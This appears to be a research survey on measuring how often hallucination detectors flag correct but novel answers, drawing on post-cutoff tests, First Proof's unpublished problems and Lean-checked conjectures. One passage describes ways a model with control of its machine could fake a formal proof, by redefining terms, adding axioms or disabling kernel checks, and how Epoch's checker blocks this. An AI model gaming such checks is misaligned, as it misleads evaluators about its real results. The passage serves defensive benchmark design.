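In one example, researchers had found that certain compounds acting on an opioid receptor strengthened pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 wrongly predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025, citing "the novelty and narrowness of the claim". It then accepted an altered version in which the pain relief did not improve.

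The question makes "no" a likely answer even for a detector that doesn't reject discoveries for being new. A narrow result may well be true and still be unlikely to appear in print by a given month, so "no" can be a sensible forecast about publication rather than a judgement about truth. The models also did about as badly on advances from before their cutoffs. GPT-5.4's accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points lower on later advances, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 3.1 points higher. If newness were the main problem, accuracy should fall more on the later advances.

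People can do this task with some success in at least one field. On 100 advances in AI, people who received the same background evidence as GPT-4o were right 73.0% of the time, against 52.5% for the model. However, many of the results were already public when they took part. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but some familiarity may have remained.

An older test gave a much more favourable result. In BrainBench, a model reads two versions of a neuroscience abstract from 2023, the published one and one in which neuroscientists have changed the result. The model chooses the version with lower perplexity, meaning the one whose words it finds more probable on average. Perplexity is the simplest uncertainty detector, used as a baseline. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that models chose the published version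 more often than human experts did. Performance fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences with the changed results, so they were using the background and methods to judge the findings.

However, choosing between two abstracts is easier than judging one. A detector with a fixed threshold could assign the true version a higher probability than the false one and still flag both. It is also unclear what the perplexity reflects. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards did as well as models trained on text in normal order, which suggests that statistical patterns in the literature are enough for the task.

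General fact-checking doesn't settle the matter either. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from after 2025. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), the same model's accuracy rose from 72.57% on claims made before its cutoff to 80.45% on later ones. One explanation offered in that paper is that claims made after the cutoff can concern events from before it. As with the *UQ* validators, accuracy could also hide a high false-flag rate if most of the later claims were false. Checking for this requires counting the rejected true claims separately, which would be possible with a dataset such as *Matter-of-Fact* (2025). It contains 8,400 claims about materials science, and the test claims come from papers submitted between 2024 and April 2025.

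### Items labelled "no relation"

Facts that postdate training come with good labels for what has been discovered, but not for what hasn't. In TruthHypo, 674 of the 2,024 items are pairs labelled "no relation" because the database contains no direct relation between them. That label is probably right for most pairs. But if a gene and a chemical do interact and nobody has discovered it, a model that proposes the interaction is marked wrong, and a detector that flags it gets credit.

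The published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to reconstruct GPT-4o-mini's answers in the run with both outside sources.

| Label | Model gave the labelled answer | Model gave the wrong relation | Model answered "no relation" | Model proposed a relation where the label has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation found after the split | 796 | 435 | 119 | – | 1,350 |
| "No relation" | 417 | – | – | 257 | 674 |

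The 257 proposed relations in the last row all count as false, but if the model produced any correct answers that nobody knew, they are among them. The rest of the test contains only answers that were new to the model. Whether those are an adequate substitute for answers new to everyone is a separate question.

Over a third of the 1,213 answers that count as correct are also "no relation", and a detector that accepts one of these has not accepted a discovery.

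The simplest fix is to exclude those 674 items when calculating the false-flag rate. That would leave 796 correct answers and 554 false ones. A rate based on 796 answers has a margin of error of at most 3.5 percentage points, much smaller than the margin for a rate based on the 65 correct answers in the validators' test on Humanity's Last Exam.

Altered claims have a milder form of the same problem. When Wu and colleagues change a published result and label the new version "no", the source paper usually contradicts it, but another experiment might find the altered result under other conditions.

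### Leakage from after the cutoff

A post-cutoff test assumes that the model hasn't seen the answers, but a developer's stated cutoff is weak evidence for this. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models about 2,226 dated economic facts, such as monthly inflation figures. They set aside questions that a model could answer by repeating last month's value, and corrected for the Federal Reserve's tendency to leave interest rates unchanged. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. An error in this direction is harmless for a post-cutoff test, but it shows that a stated cutoff can be an inaccurate guide to what a model knows.

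Asking a model which facts it knows doesn't help much in finding questions it can't answer. GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. Of the facts it said it did not know, it got 61% right, when guessing would have gotten about 27%. A researcher who kept only the questions a model claims not to know would therefore keep many whose answers it does know.

Telling a model to forget old facts also doesn't make them a substitute for new ones. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), as its title indicates, found that this kind of instruction doesn't work for forecasting questions either. It gave models an artificial cutoff and compared their forecasts on questions resolved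 before and after their real cutoff. The two sets of forecasts would be about equally good if the instruction worked.

TruthHypo may also test models on relations they saw in training. Its seen papers end with 2022 and its unseen papers start in 2024, so papers from 2023 belong to neither group. Xiong and colleagues describe a filter that removes a pair only if the seen papers already link it. A relation first reported in spring 2023 and confirmed by two papers in 2024 would pass this filter, even though GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, could have seen the first report. TruthHypo requires several papers to report each relation, which probably makes this problem more common, since a relation confirmed repeatedly in 2024 often has an earlier report. Preprints can cause the same problem, because a paper published in 2024 may have been online for months. Wu and colleagues address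 this by searching several indexes and preprint servers for each paper's earliest date.

Leakage mostly lowers the false-flag rate. A model that has read the answer will usually be more certain of it, so the detector will flag fewer correct answers than it would if they were really new. A low false-flag rate on a leaky test is therefore only weak evidence that the detector handles new answers well, but a high rate still counts against it.

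### Dates and new names

The opposite worry is that a detector may flag a new truth because of its date or an unfamiliar name in it. The reason may not matter to a user who loses a true answer, but it matters for predicting how the detector will treat novel correct answers. A model that proposes a new relation will usually describe it with names from its training data, while news from after the cutoff contains many names that were not in that data.

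Research on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, shows how easily dates can spoil a comparison. A popular test, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as texts that were in the data and pages about events from 2023 onwards as texts that were not. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a classifier on the word counts of each text, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly including 5% of the others. At the same error rate, the best published method that did use the model identified 43.2%, and a method that only read the dates in the text identified 52.3%.

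Choosing texts from closer dates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues found that articles posted to arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or the marker of a conference whose deadline fell that month. *SoK* (2024) found strong differences in wording in all six datasets it examined, again using a classifier without a language model. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) concluded that the methods were separating texts by period instead of detecting training data. Moving the dates forward doesn't solve the problem either. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) warns that WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, probably has the same flaw because it was collected the same way.

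A detector could score well on a post-cutoff test by recognising dates if most of the correct answers are old facts and most of the false ones concern recent events. To prevent this, the test can use true and false statements from the same period, with the same names in both. TruthHypo roughly does this by asking about named pairs, and Wu and colleagues remove newly coined acronyms and names of methods from their questions.

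Probes may be especially sensitive to such cues, since a classifier trained on activations will use whatever separates its two groups. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. A probe could then tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. The activations also separated names the model had seen from names it had not. These results show that activations can carry information about newness, which a probe trained to find falsehoods might pick up by accident. They don't show that models mark real facts with dates, because the order of the names came from the stages of an artificial training run.

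*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that probes respond to familiarity. The study divided a model's false answers into two groups. The first group relied on a strong association with the subject, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he lived. The second group did not, as when a model invents a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about. For LLaMA, detectors separated the second group from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the first group with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

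If they are right, a probe could flag a correct answer as an invention because the model worked it out instead of recalling it. Their experiment doesn't test this, because its correct answers were facts stored in the model. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish family of models, finds that models recognise a name long before they have reliable facts about it. A probe might therefore either flag or accept a new truth about a well-known gene.

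Giving the same statements to two models from the same family, one trained before the discovery and one after, could separate the effect of newness from the effect of wording. Because the statements would be identical, a higher false-flag rate with the older model couldn't come from the text alone. The newer model would probably differ in other ways, so the comparison should include true statements that both models had the chance to learn. If the older model's detector also flags more of those, the extra flags on the discovery may have little to do with its being new.

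## The case for unpublished results held back by their authors

Unpublished results avoid the leakage that can spoil a post-cutoff test. If a mathematician has proved a lemma and the proof exists only in her files, no model has been trained on it and no evidence checker can find it, but she can still tell whether a model's answer is right.

A test of detectors on such results would take six steps.

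1. **Collect results.** Researchers submit questions that they have answered but not published, and another expert checks each answer.
2. **Keep them off the internet.** This includes chatbots, since a company may train its next model on what users type.
3. **Register the answers.** The organisers post an encrypted copy or lodge the answers with a third party, so that nobody can change them after seeing what the model wrote.
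4. **Run the model** on the questions.
5. **Score the detector.** The detector flags some of the model's answers. Experts who haven't seen the flags label every answer, and the organisers count the correct answers that the detector flagged.
6. **Publish** the questions, answers, labels and flags.

First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, has done all of this except run a detector. The project grades the systems that solve the problems.

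### First Proof's three batches

The project began in February 2026 as an informal experiment. Eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished work and promised to reveal the encrypted answers a week later, as the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Anyone could try the problems. The organisers didn't grade the solutions or check how much help the models got from people.

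According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two held up under expert review. OpenAI tried the problems with a model it was still training. It first thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, then at least six, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of the six. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* adds that people picked some of the proofs as the best of a few attempts. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet. So even though the first batch's answers were secret, there were no reliable labels for which submitted proofs were correct.

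*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) was much stricter. It collected ten new problems whose authors had proofs of at most eight pages. The authors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system whose provider retained data. They also registered a statement in advance about each proof's strategy, novelty and difficulty, and one outside expert checked each proof. At the end of May, the organisers used their own cloud machines to run four AI systems. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at the ten problems, with no human help.

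This produced 39 solutions, one fewer than expected, because server errors left one system without an answer to Problem 6. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three of 30 expert referees. Referees could choose "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" or "reject", and the first two counted as a pass. When a proof had an error, they chose minor revisions if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction, and major revisions if not. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

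The third batch followed in October 2026, with five systems and proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved each of the ten problems. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. A wrong answer could lose points, which encouraged systems to submit nothing when unsure.

The table gives the results by system. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) names the underlying models, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the second batch's verdicts and the third batch's totals. Most of the systems are harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times and check the work in between.

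| Batch | System | Solutions submitted | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Second | Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Third | ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Third | MerLean | 10 | 4 | 6 |
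| Third | Siege (Anthropic, using Claude Opus 5.5) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | Humanize (using the open-weight model Kimi K3) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Siege withheld five of its solutions, so in effect it ran a detector on its own work. Three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. If any of the withheld solutions were also correct, Siege flagged them wrongly, but the referees never saw them. First Proof has published the systems' logs, so an expert could still check any drafts that survive there.

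### Using the referees' verdicts as an answer key

The two graded batches contain 40 correct answers and 44 that failed. To test a detector, a researcher could give it each problem with a solution and measure what share of the 40 correct answers it flags. A detector that flagged everything would be right about 44 of the 84 answers, or 52%. The same strategy scored 87% on the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, so accuracy would be much less misleading here.

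The labels also seem reliable. In the second batch, referees disagreed in only one of 39 cases about whether a solution should pass, going by the recommendations that Jiang and colleagues list. But the referees met in person and could ask one another mathematical questions, so their judgements weren't fully independent.

However, the verdicts apply to whole proofs, while a detector may react to a single sentence. For nine of the 17 passing solutions in the second batch, at least one referee noted a mathematical error or gap that needed correcting. A detector that flagged one of these solutions for the same reason would have found a real problem, but the flag would be scored as false because the solution passed. A strict answer key would count only the eight solutions without such a remark as correct, about half as many.

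Failed solutions also need sorting. At least four of the 22 in the second batch included an admission that they were incomplete, and it would be fairer to count these as abstentions. Doing so changes the miss rate but not the false-flag rate.

An evidence checker that treated poor citation as a sign of falsehood would flag many correct proofs. Referees reported missing or incorrect references in at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions. All three correct solutions to Problem 2 closely followed a published paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, on a related question about Möbius bands, and two didn't cite it.

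The same referee reports describe false answers that an evidence checker ought to catch. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real paper for a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, then deduced the result in a few lines. The paper doesn't contain that theorem. A checker would catch this by looking for the theorem in the paper, but not by only confirming that the paper exists. On Problem 10, Momus invented a definition and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in the required generality.

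Not every family of detectors can use these solutions equally well.

- **Validators** need only the problem and the solution, so a researcher could run them on all 84 answers.
- **Uncertainty detectors** need repeated answers from the system that wrote the solution. Ten runs of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the second batch would cost about $1,170, and ten runs of GPT-6 Astra on the third about $360, at the prices the organisers paid. ProofCouncil's second-batch run cost $3,186, so ten would cost about $32,000.
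- **Probes** need a model's internal activations, which are available only for the open-weight Kimi K3. Humanize, the system built on it, produced no correct solutions, so there is nothing from which to calculate a false-flag rate on its own answers. A researcher could feed other systems' solutions through Kimi K3, but that would test handed statements.

Semantic entropy is also hard to apply to four of the ten problems in the second batch, which state the conclusion and ask for a proof. If a model writes ten different proofs, all ten end with the same sentence, so the entropy of the conclusions is zero whether the proofs are right or wrong. Grouping the proofs by their reasoning would need a new method for deciding when two proofs are the same.

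Jiang and colleagues have already run something like a validator on First Proof problems. Their system, Ansatz, has a language model check each intermediate claim before other parts of the system can build on it. In one experiment, the models that proposed the claims also reviewed them and rejected three of 831. When a fresh copy of the checker reviewed 206 of the accepted claims, it rejected 20. This suggests that a validator is stricter when it didn't propose the claims itself, though the 206 weren't a random sample. The false-flag rate is unknown because no expert determined whether the 20 rejected claims were false.

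Timing also matters now that the solutions are public. Ansatz ran on the second batch in September 2026, three months after First Proof had published the answers and referee reports. Jiang and colleagues disabled web search, but that can't remove anything a model learned during training. A detector built on a recent model could also have learned the answers that way. First Proof plans another batch for the first half of January 2027, and the organisers could run a few detectors on the solutions before publishing the grades. This would add little work, since the referees would be grading the solutions anyway.

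### Problem 5 and correct answers that differ from the authors'

A detector that has access to the authors' solution might seem better than one that doesn't. Problem 5 shows how it could go wrong.

The problem concerns an equation for heat spreading along a rod under random noise, with an extra push that acts only where the temperature is exactly zero. The question is whether the system can have more than one long-run equilibrium, meaning a probability distribution that stays the same over time. The problem's authors took four to five weeks to prove that the system has at most one.

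ProofCouncil reached the same conclusion by a different method. It used the stochastic sewing lemma, a recent technique, to control the irregular push, then applied Girsanov's theorem, a classical result, to compare the equation with a simpler one whose equilibrium is known. The proof also established a stronger intermediate result than the authors' own proof did. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless.

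In their registered statement, the authors explain that the push is too irregular for the classical methods one might try, including an argument using Girsanov's theorem. They also mention a 2011 paper according to which another standard property seemed out of reach. An evidence checker with this statement in its library would find text that appears to rule out part of ProofCouncil's approach, and might flag a correct proof. The statement describes obstacles to the usual methods, and ProofCouncil's first step overcame those obstacles, but a checker that compares sentences could easily miss this.

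Comparing only the conclusions would fail in the opposite direction. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof that there is at most one equilibrium. Its proof relied on a misquoted theorem, which it said held everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and all three referees rejected it. A comparison of conclusions would accept both answers, while a comparison of methods might reject both. The referees could separate them because they followed the arguments. (A proof assistant could do so too if somebody translated the proofs into its language.)

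Problem 9 would cause even more trouble for a comparison with the authors' answer, because it has many correct answers. It asks for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a description of objects that the coefficients count. Three systems gave correct interpretations, all different from each other and from the authors'. A labeller that looked for the authors' version would probably mark all three as false and reward a detector for flagging them.

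Sometimes a system proved something that the authors apparently hadn't known. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality always holds. The authors' solution covered all values up to 10⁻⁴⁶, while ProofCouncil proved it for some much larger ones, including the family *p* = 2/*k* for whole numbers *k* of 6 or more. Abouzaid and colleagues describe that result as apparently novel, and the referees confirmed it about a week after the system produced it. It seems that nobody knew the result beforehand, so an answer key made in advance could not have contained it.

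### True results with false twins

Giving the detector a true result and an altered, false version of it (a "false twin") is less expensive than having experts read proofs, because nobody has to grade an answer. The two texts are also almost identical, so they differ little in date, topic or style.

BrainBench, the 2024 test with neuroscience abstracts, used this design, but its abstracts came from published papers. Their authors had not held the results back, though the results may have been new to some models.

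Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, apply the design to research plans. They take experiments from machine-learning papers and use a language model to write a version of each plan with one methodological flaw, such as a comparison in which one method gets more tuning. Other model-based checks confirm that the original plan matches the paper and that the change alters the experiment. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs. The typical plan is about 1,050 words long, and the typical change affects 2% of the text. The model being tested sees each pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it chooses the sounder plan both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

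Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although it was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately. Its verdict often changed when the plans swapped places. A detector that reads one answer at a time can't be affected by the order of two plans, but this instability is a reason to be cautious about relying on a single verdict from a language model.

The reasons models gave for their mistakes are more relevant to new truths. Some models chose the flawed plan because it followed common practice in the field, and marked the original down for its unusual choice. A validator with this bias would tend to flag correct answers that depart from convention. The examples show that the bias exists, but not how many correct answers it would cause a validator to flag.

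*Tampered ML* also takes its plans from published papers, from three major conferences between 2024 and 2026, which a model may have read. In one example, a model claimed to remember the original paper, misquoted it, and chose the flawed plan because it matched the invented quotation. A model couldn't correctly recognise a paper that was unpublished.

The labels also have limits. The original plan only has to be sounder than its twin, so a detector that flagged both might be right about both. Human validators judged a sample of the pairs, from which Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all pairs are valid (confidence interval 81% to 91%). The remaining 14%, about 260 pairs, are doubtful. If Opus 5 failed on all of them, they would account for 14 of its 22 percentage points of error.

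The design would work better with results that really are unpublished. For example, a team might have finished a survey experiment in social science but not yet reported it. The true statement might be that a message increased support for a policy, and the false twin that it reduced support. Alternatively, a model could forecast the result, and the detector could judge the forecast. In either case, the team could use its data to label the answer with almost no extra work.

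The test would need to guard against two problems. Many teams publish a plan before they run an experiment, and a model could guess the result if the plan states what they expect. A small measured effect may also have the wrong sign by chance, so that the statement labelled true is actually false. Restricting the test to large, clear effects would fix most of this, but it would also exclude the subtle results on which a detector is most likely to perform poorly.

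A false twin needs just as much care in mathematics. Problem 2 asks for a proof that √3 is the smallest limit for a certain kind of folded band. Replacing √3 with 2 would be an easy way to make a false twin, but Schwartz's published paper has √3 as the constant for a closely related problem. A detector could therefore choose correctly by matching the number, even though the result itself is unpublished.

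In any field, the researcher should give the detector the true and false versions of a result separately and count how often it flags the true one. This would measure the false-flag rate on statements the researcher supplies, so it couldn't replace a test like First Proof's, in which models write the answers.

### Selection, cost and sample size

The problems in First Proof are not typical unpublished results. Before the second batch, their authors tried them on several models, including two settings of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model's search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers kept.

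Screening out problems that models can already solve makes sense for a test of solvers, but it also affects a test of detectors. If one of the screening models served as the judge in the correctness check from *UQ*, its own attempt would probably fail on all ten problems, so a correct answer would not match it. The false-flag rate would be higher than on unpublished results in general. That rate might still be realistic for important discoveries, since a question that a current model can answer in half an hour probably won't remain open for long.

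The length limits select in the other direction because they exclude any result that needs a 50-page proof. A validator also has more chances to find fault with a long proof than with a short one.

Most of the burden is human work. The four system runs in the second batch cost about $9,100 in total. Labelling the 39 solutions took about 100 referee recommendations, or roughly six for each correct answer. The problems' authors had already spent anywhere from a few hours to several months finding the results. By donating them, they agreed to delay publication and to avoid consulting for AI companies for several months.

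Questions with short, unique answers would need no referees. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) mentions one such benchmark, Benchmarks in Leipzig, which has 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. A similar set with unpublished answers could be much larger than a First Proof batch. But it would leave out cases such as ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5, where the conclusion is right and the proof is wrong.

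Sample size is the most serious limit. Suppose a detector sees 20 correct answers and flags none of them. Its true false-flag rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no flags in *n* independent correct answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the data can't exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 answers this gives 13.9%, so a detector with a perfect record might still reject one new truth in seven.

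| Correct answers, none flagged | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 8 (second batch, no mathematical corrections requested) | 31.2% |
| 17 (second batch, all passes) | 16.2% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 (second and third batches) | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The 7.2% bound for 40 answers is too optimistic because the answers aren't independent. For example, all four systems in the second batch solved Problem 7 with similar counterexamples, and a detector that accepts one of these solutions will probably accept the others. The 40 answers cover 17 problems. If a detector treated all correct solutions to a problem alike, the bound would be 16.2%.

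Reaching 59 solved problems would take at least five more batches, even if some system solved every problem. Reaching 299 this way isn't practical. Handed statements are a more promising way to reach 299, because that many researchers could each contribute one unpublished result and a false twin, and nobody would have to referee a proof.

A high false-flag rate is much easier to detect. The strictest validator in *UQ* flagged about three quarters of the correct answers to exam questions. If it also flagged 30 of First Proof's 40 correct solutions, the 95% confidence interval for its false-flag rate would run from 60% to 86% (by Wilson's method, treating the answers as independent). Even allowing for the overlap between solutions, that would be good evidence that the validator rejects most correct proofs of this kind. The labels needed to check this are already public.

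## The case for conjectures that a computer can check

First Proof needed about 100 referee recommendations to label 39 solutions. A proof assistant could replace the referees if somebody wrote each problem and its solution in a formal language. In Lean, the proof assistant used in most of this work, a small program called the kernel checks each step against the axioms and earlier results. The proof can be written after the model answers, so nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. This works only for claims that can be written formally, which are mostly mathematical.

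### Turning a conjecture into a test item

A test of hallucination detectors on open conjectures would have five steps.

1. A mathematician states an open conjecture in Lean and leaves the proof blank.
2. A model claims that the conjecture is true or that it is false.
3. The detector scores the claim without seeing a proof, and the researcher records the score.
4. Provers, who may be people or models, look for a proof of the conjecture and for a proof of its negation.
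5. Lean checks what they find. If the model claimed that the conjecture was true, an accepted proof makes the claim correct, and an accepted proof of the negation makes it false.

The proof has to stay hidden from the detector in step 3. Otherwise the detector could check it in Lean, and its score would not measure how well it judges unproved claims.

Uncertainty detectors suit this format better than First Proof, where four problems stated the conclusion in advance. Here the model has to choose between "true" and "false", so repeated answers can disagree. Ten answers split evenly between the two have a semantic entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two meanings. But a model might say "true" ten times just because people seldom publish conjectures they expect to fail.

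If the detector also reads the model's informal argument, Lean's label covers only part of what the detector judges. The conclusion may be true even though the argument is invalid, as in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to First Proof's Problem 5. A detector that flagged such an answer would be right about the argument, but the test would count the flag as a false positive.

Labelling the argument requires translating it into Lean step by step. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that did this for two research papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, proving 258 lemmas and theorems. Each accepted lemma could serve as a separate correct test item. A failed translation is harder to interpret, since a sound argument may use a standard theorem that is missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The translator may also repair a gap without noticing, so that Lean accepts a slightly different argument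 from the one the detector read.

### How a model refuted Sun's conjecture

The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) contains thousands of sequences and many conjectures about them. One of these, which Zhi-Wei Sun proposed in 2013, concerns the numbers 2ᵏ − k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which begin 1, 2, 5, 12, 27. Divide each by n and keep the remainder. Let a(n) be how many terms it takes for every possible remainder to appear. For n = 3 the remainders are 1, 2, 2 and 0, so a(3) = 4. Writing $p_n$ for the nth prime number, Sun conjectured that

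$$a(n) < 2(p_n - 1) \quad \text{for every } n \ge 1.$$

For n = 3 the bound is 2 × (5 − 1) = 8, and the conjecture holds.

Researchers led by George Tsoukalas used an agent built on Google's Gemini to write Sun's conjecture and about 500 other OEIS conjectures in Lean. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) then gave 492 of the statements to several language models, which could submit a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. One model refuted Sun's conjecture for $56 with the counterexample n = 550,172.

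- The remainder 63,945 does not appear in the first 17,135,926 terms, so a(n) is at least 17,135,927. The remainders of 2ᵏ repeat every 29,400 terms, which spares the proof from checking 17 million terms one at a time.
- The 550,172nd prime is below 8,567,965, so Sun's bound is at most 17,135,926.
- Every remainder does appear eventually. This sounds like a formality, but Lean takes the least element of an empty set of natural numbers to be 0. Without this step, a(n) could have been 0 and the conjecture would have held at this n.

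The estimates leave a margin of only one. A separate checker then confirmed that the submission proved the negation of the original statement and used no extra axioms. (GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the summary of the argument that Adamczewski published, but the Lean proof is public.)

If a model had claimed beforehand that Sun's conjecture was false, that would have been, as far as anyone knows, a novel correct answer. A detector that tried small values of n would have found that the conjecture held for them, and an evidence checker would have found only an encyclopedia entry proposing the conjecture. Both would probably have flagged the claim.

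### Three collections of open conjectures

The largest collection is Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), which contains 7,559 Lean statements. Of these, 1,642 are open research conjectures, 2,923 are solved problems, and the rest are supporting material such as tests of definitions. Number theory and combinatorics are the most common subjects. Experts in Lean and the relevant mathematics review each contribution, and automated provers are regularly run on the statements to expose mistakes.

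The statements exist before the proofs, so nobody can adjust a conjecture to fit a proof they already have. In July 2026, a mathematician announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps. He had found it with Claude Fable 5. A Lean proof then confirmed that the counterexample disproves the statement already in Formal Conjectures.

Many open conjectures are obscure, and some have easy solutions that nobody had looked for. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid these in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 still open there. He kept only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released the set in September 2026. Fifty of the statements came from Formal Conjectures. An automated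 pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them.

Epoch gave five models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and the other models settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, of which it proved three and disproved two.

Models in these runs have full control of their own machines, so they could cheat by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, adding the conjecture as an axiom, or switching off the kernel's checks. Epoch therefore passes only the text of the submission to Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compiles the text in isolation and requires the statement and every definition it depends on to match Epoch's copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. An error in the kernel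 could still cause a false proof to be accepted, and Firsching and colleagues mention one exploit, now fixed.

| Set of conjectures | Size | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of open statements from Formal Conjectures | 100 | 17 since the sample was frozen, including 3 that the literature had already settled |
| OEIS Open | 492 | 147 by Claude Opus 4.8, with up to $50 per conjecture |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 17 by 29 October 2026 |

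The cost of a label varies widely between these sets. Each OEIS conjecture that Opus 4.8 settled cost about $10. Including failed attempts raises the cost to about $127 per label, if every failed attempt used its full $50. For the Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at roughly $10,000 per solution.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

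Other groups have begun to use the Lean proofs. Epoch AI, which tracks the 68 conjectures on its web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), credits the release with solving many of them at once. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, which is some independent evidence that the proofs work in Lean. But Aryal was measuring the proofs' structure and did not check whether each formal theorem matched its manuscript.

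He found that 40% of OpenAI's formal proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of the proofs in Mathlib. If the manuscripts contain similar unnecessary claims, a validator that reads their arguments will have more chances to wrongly flag an error in a correct proof.

People may also have helped with the formal proofs. OpenAI's staff helped to formalise ten earlier results that the company published in August 2026, as *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* acknowledges. Such help doesn't affect the label, which depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof and whether it proves the right statement.

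The manuscripts without Lean proofs may be more useful for a test. A researcher could run detectors on them now, store the scores, and wait for somebody to formalise or refute the results. But a company presumably publishes the results it believes, so the test would contain few false claims.

### Why false labels are scarce

A failed search for a proof doesn't make a conjecture false. GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, about which trees a graph must contain, in only one of three attempts. Anyone who treated the two failures as refutations would have labelled a true claim false. Astra's attempts left 63 of the 68 Erdős conjectures unsettled, and 12 of those 63 now have solutions. Adamczewski estimates that the best current models would settle about 216 of the OEIS conjectures with $200 each, compared with the 147 that Opus 4.8 settled with $50.

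Labeling a claim false requires refuting it, and how hard that is depends on the claim's form. A single counterexample refutes a claim about every number, as with Sun's conjecture. Refuting a claim that something exists takes a general argument that rules out every candidate.

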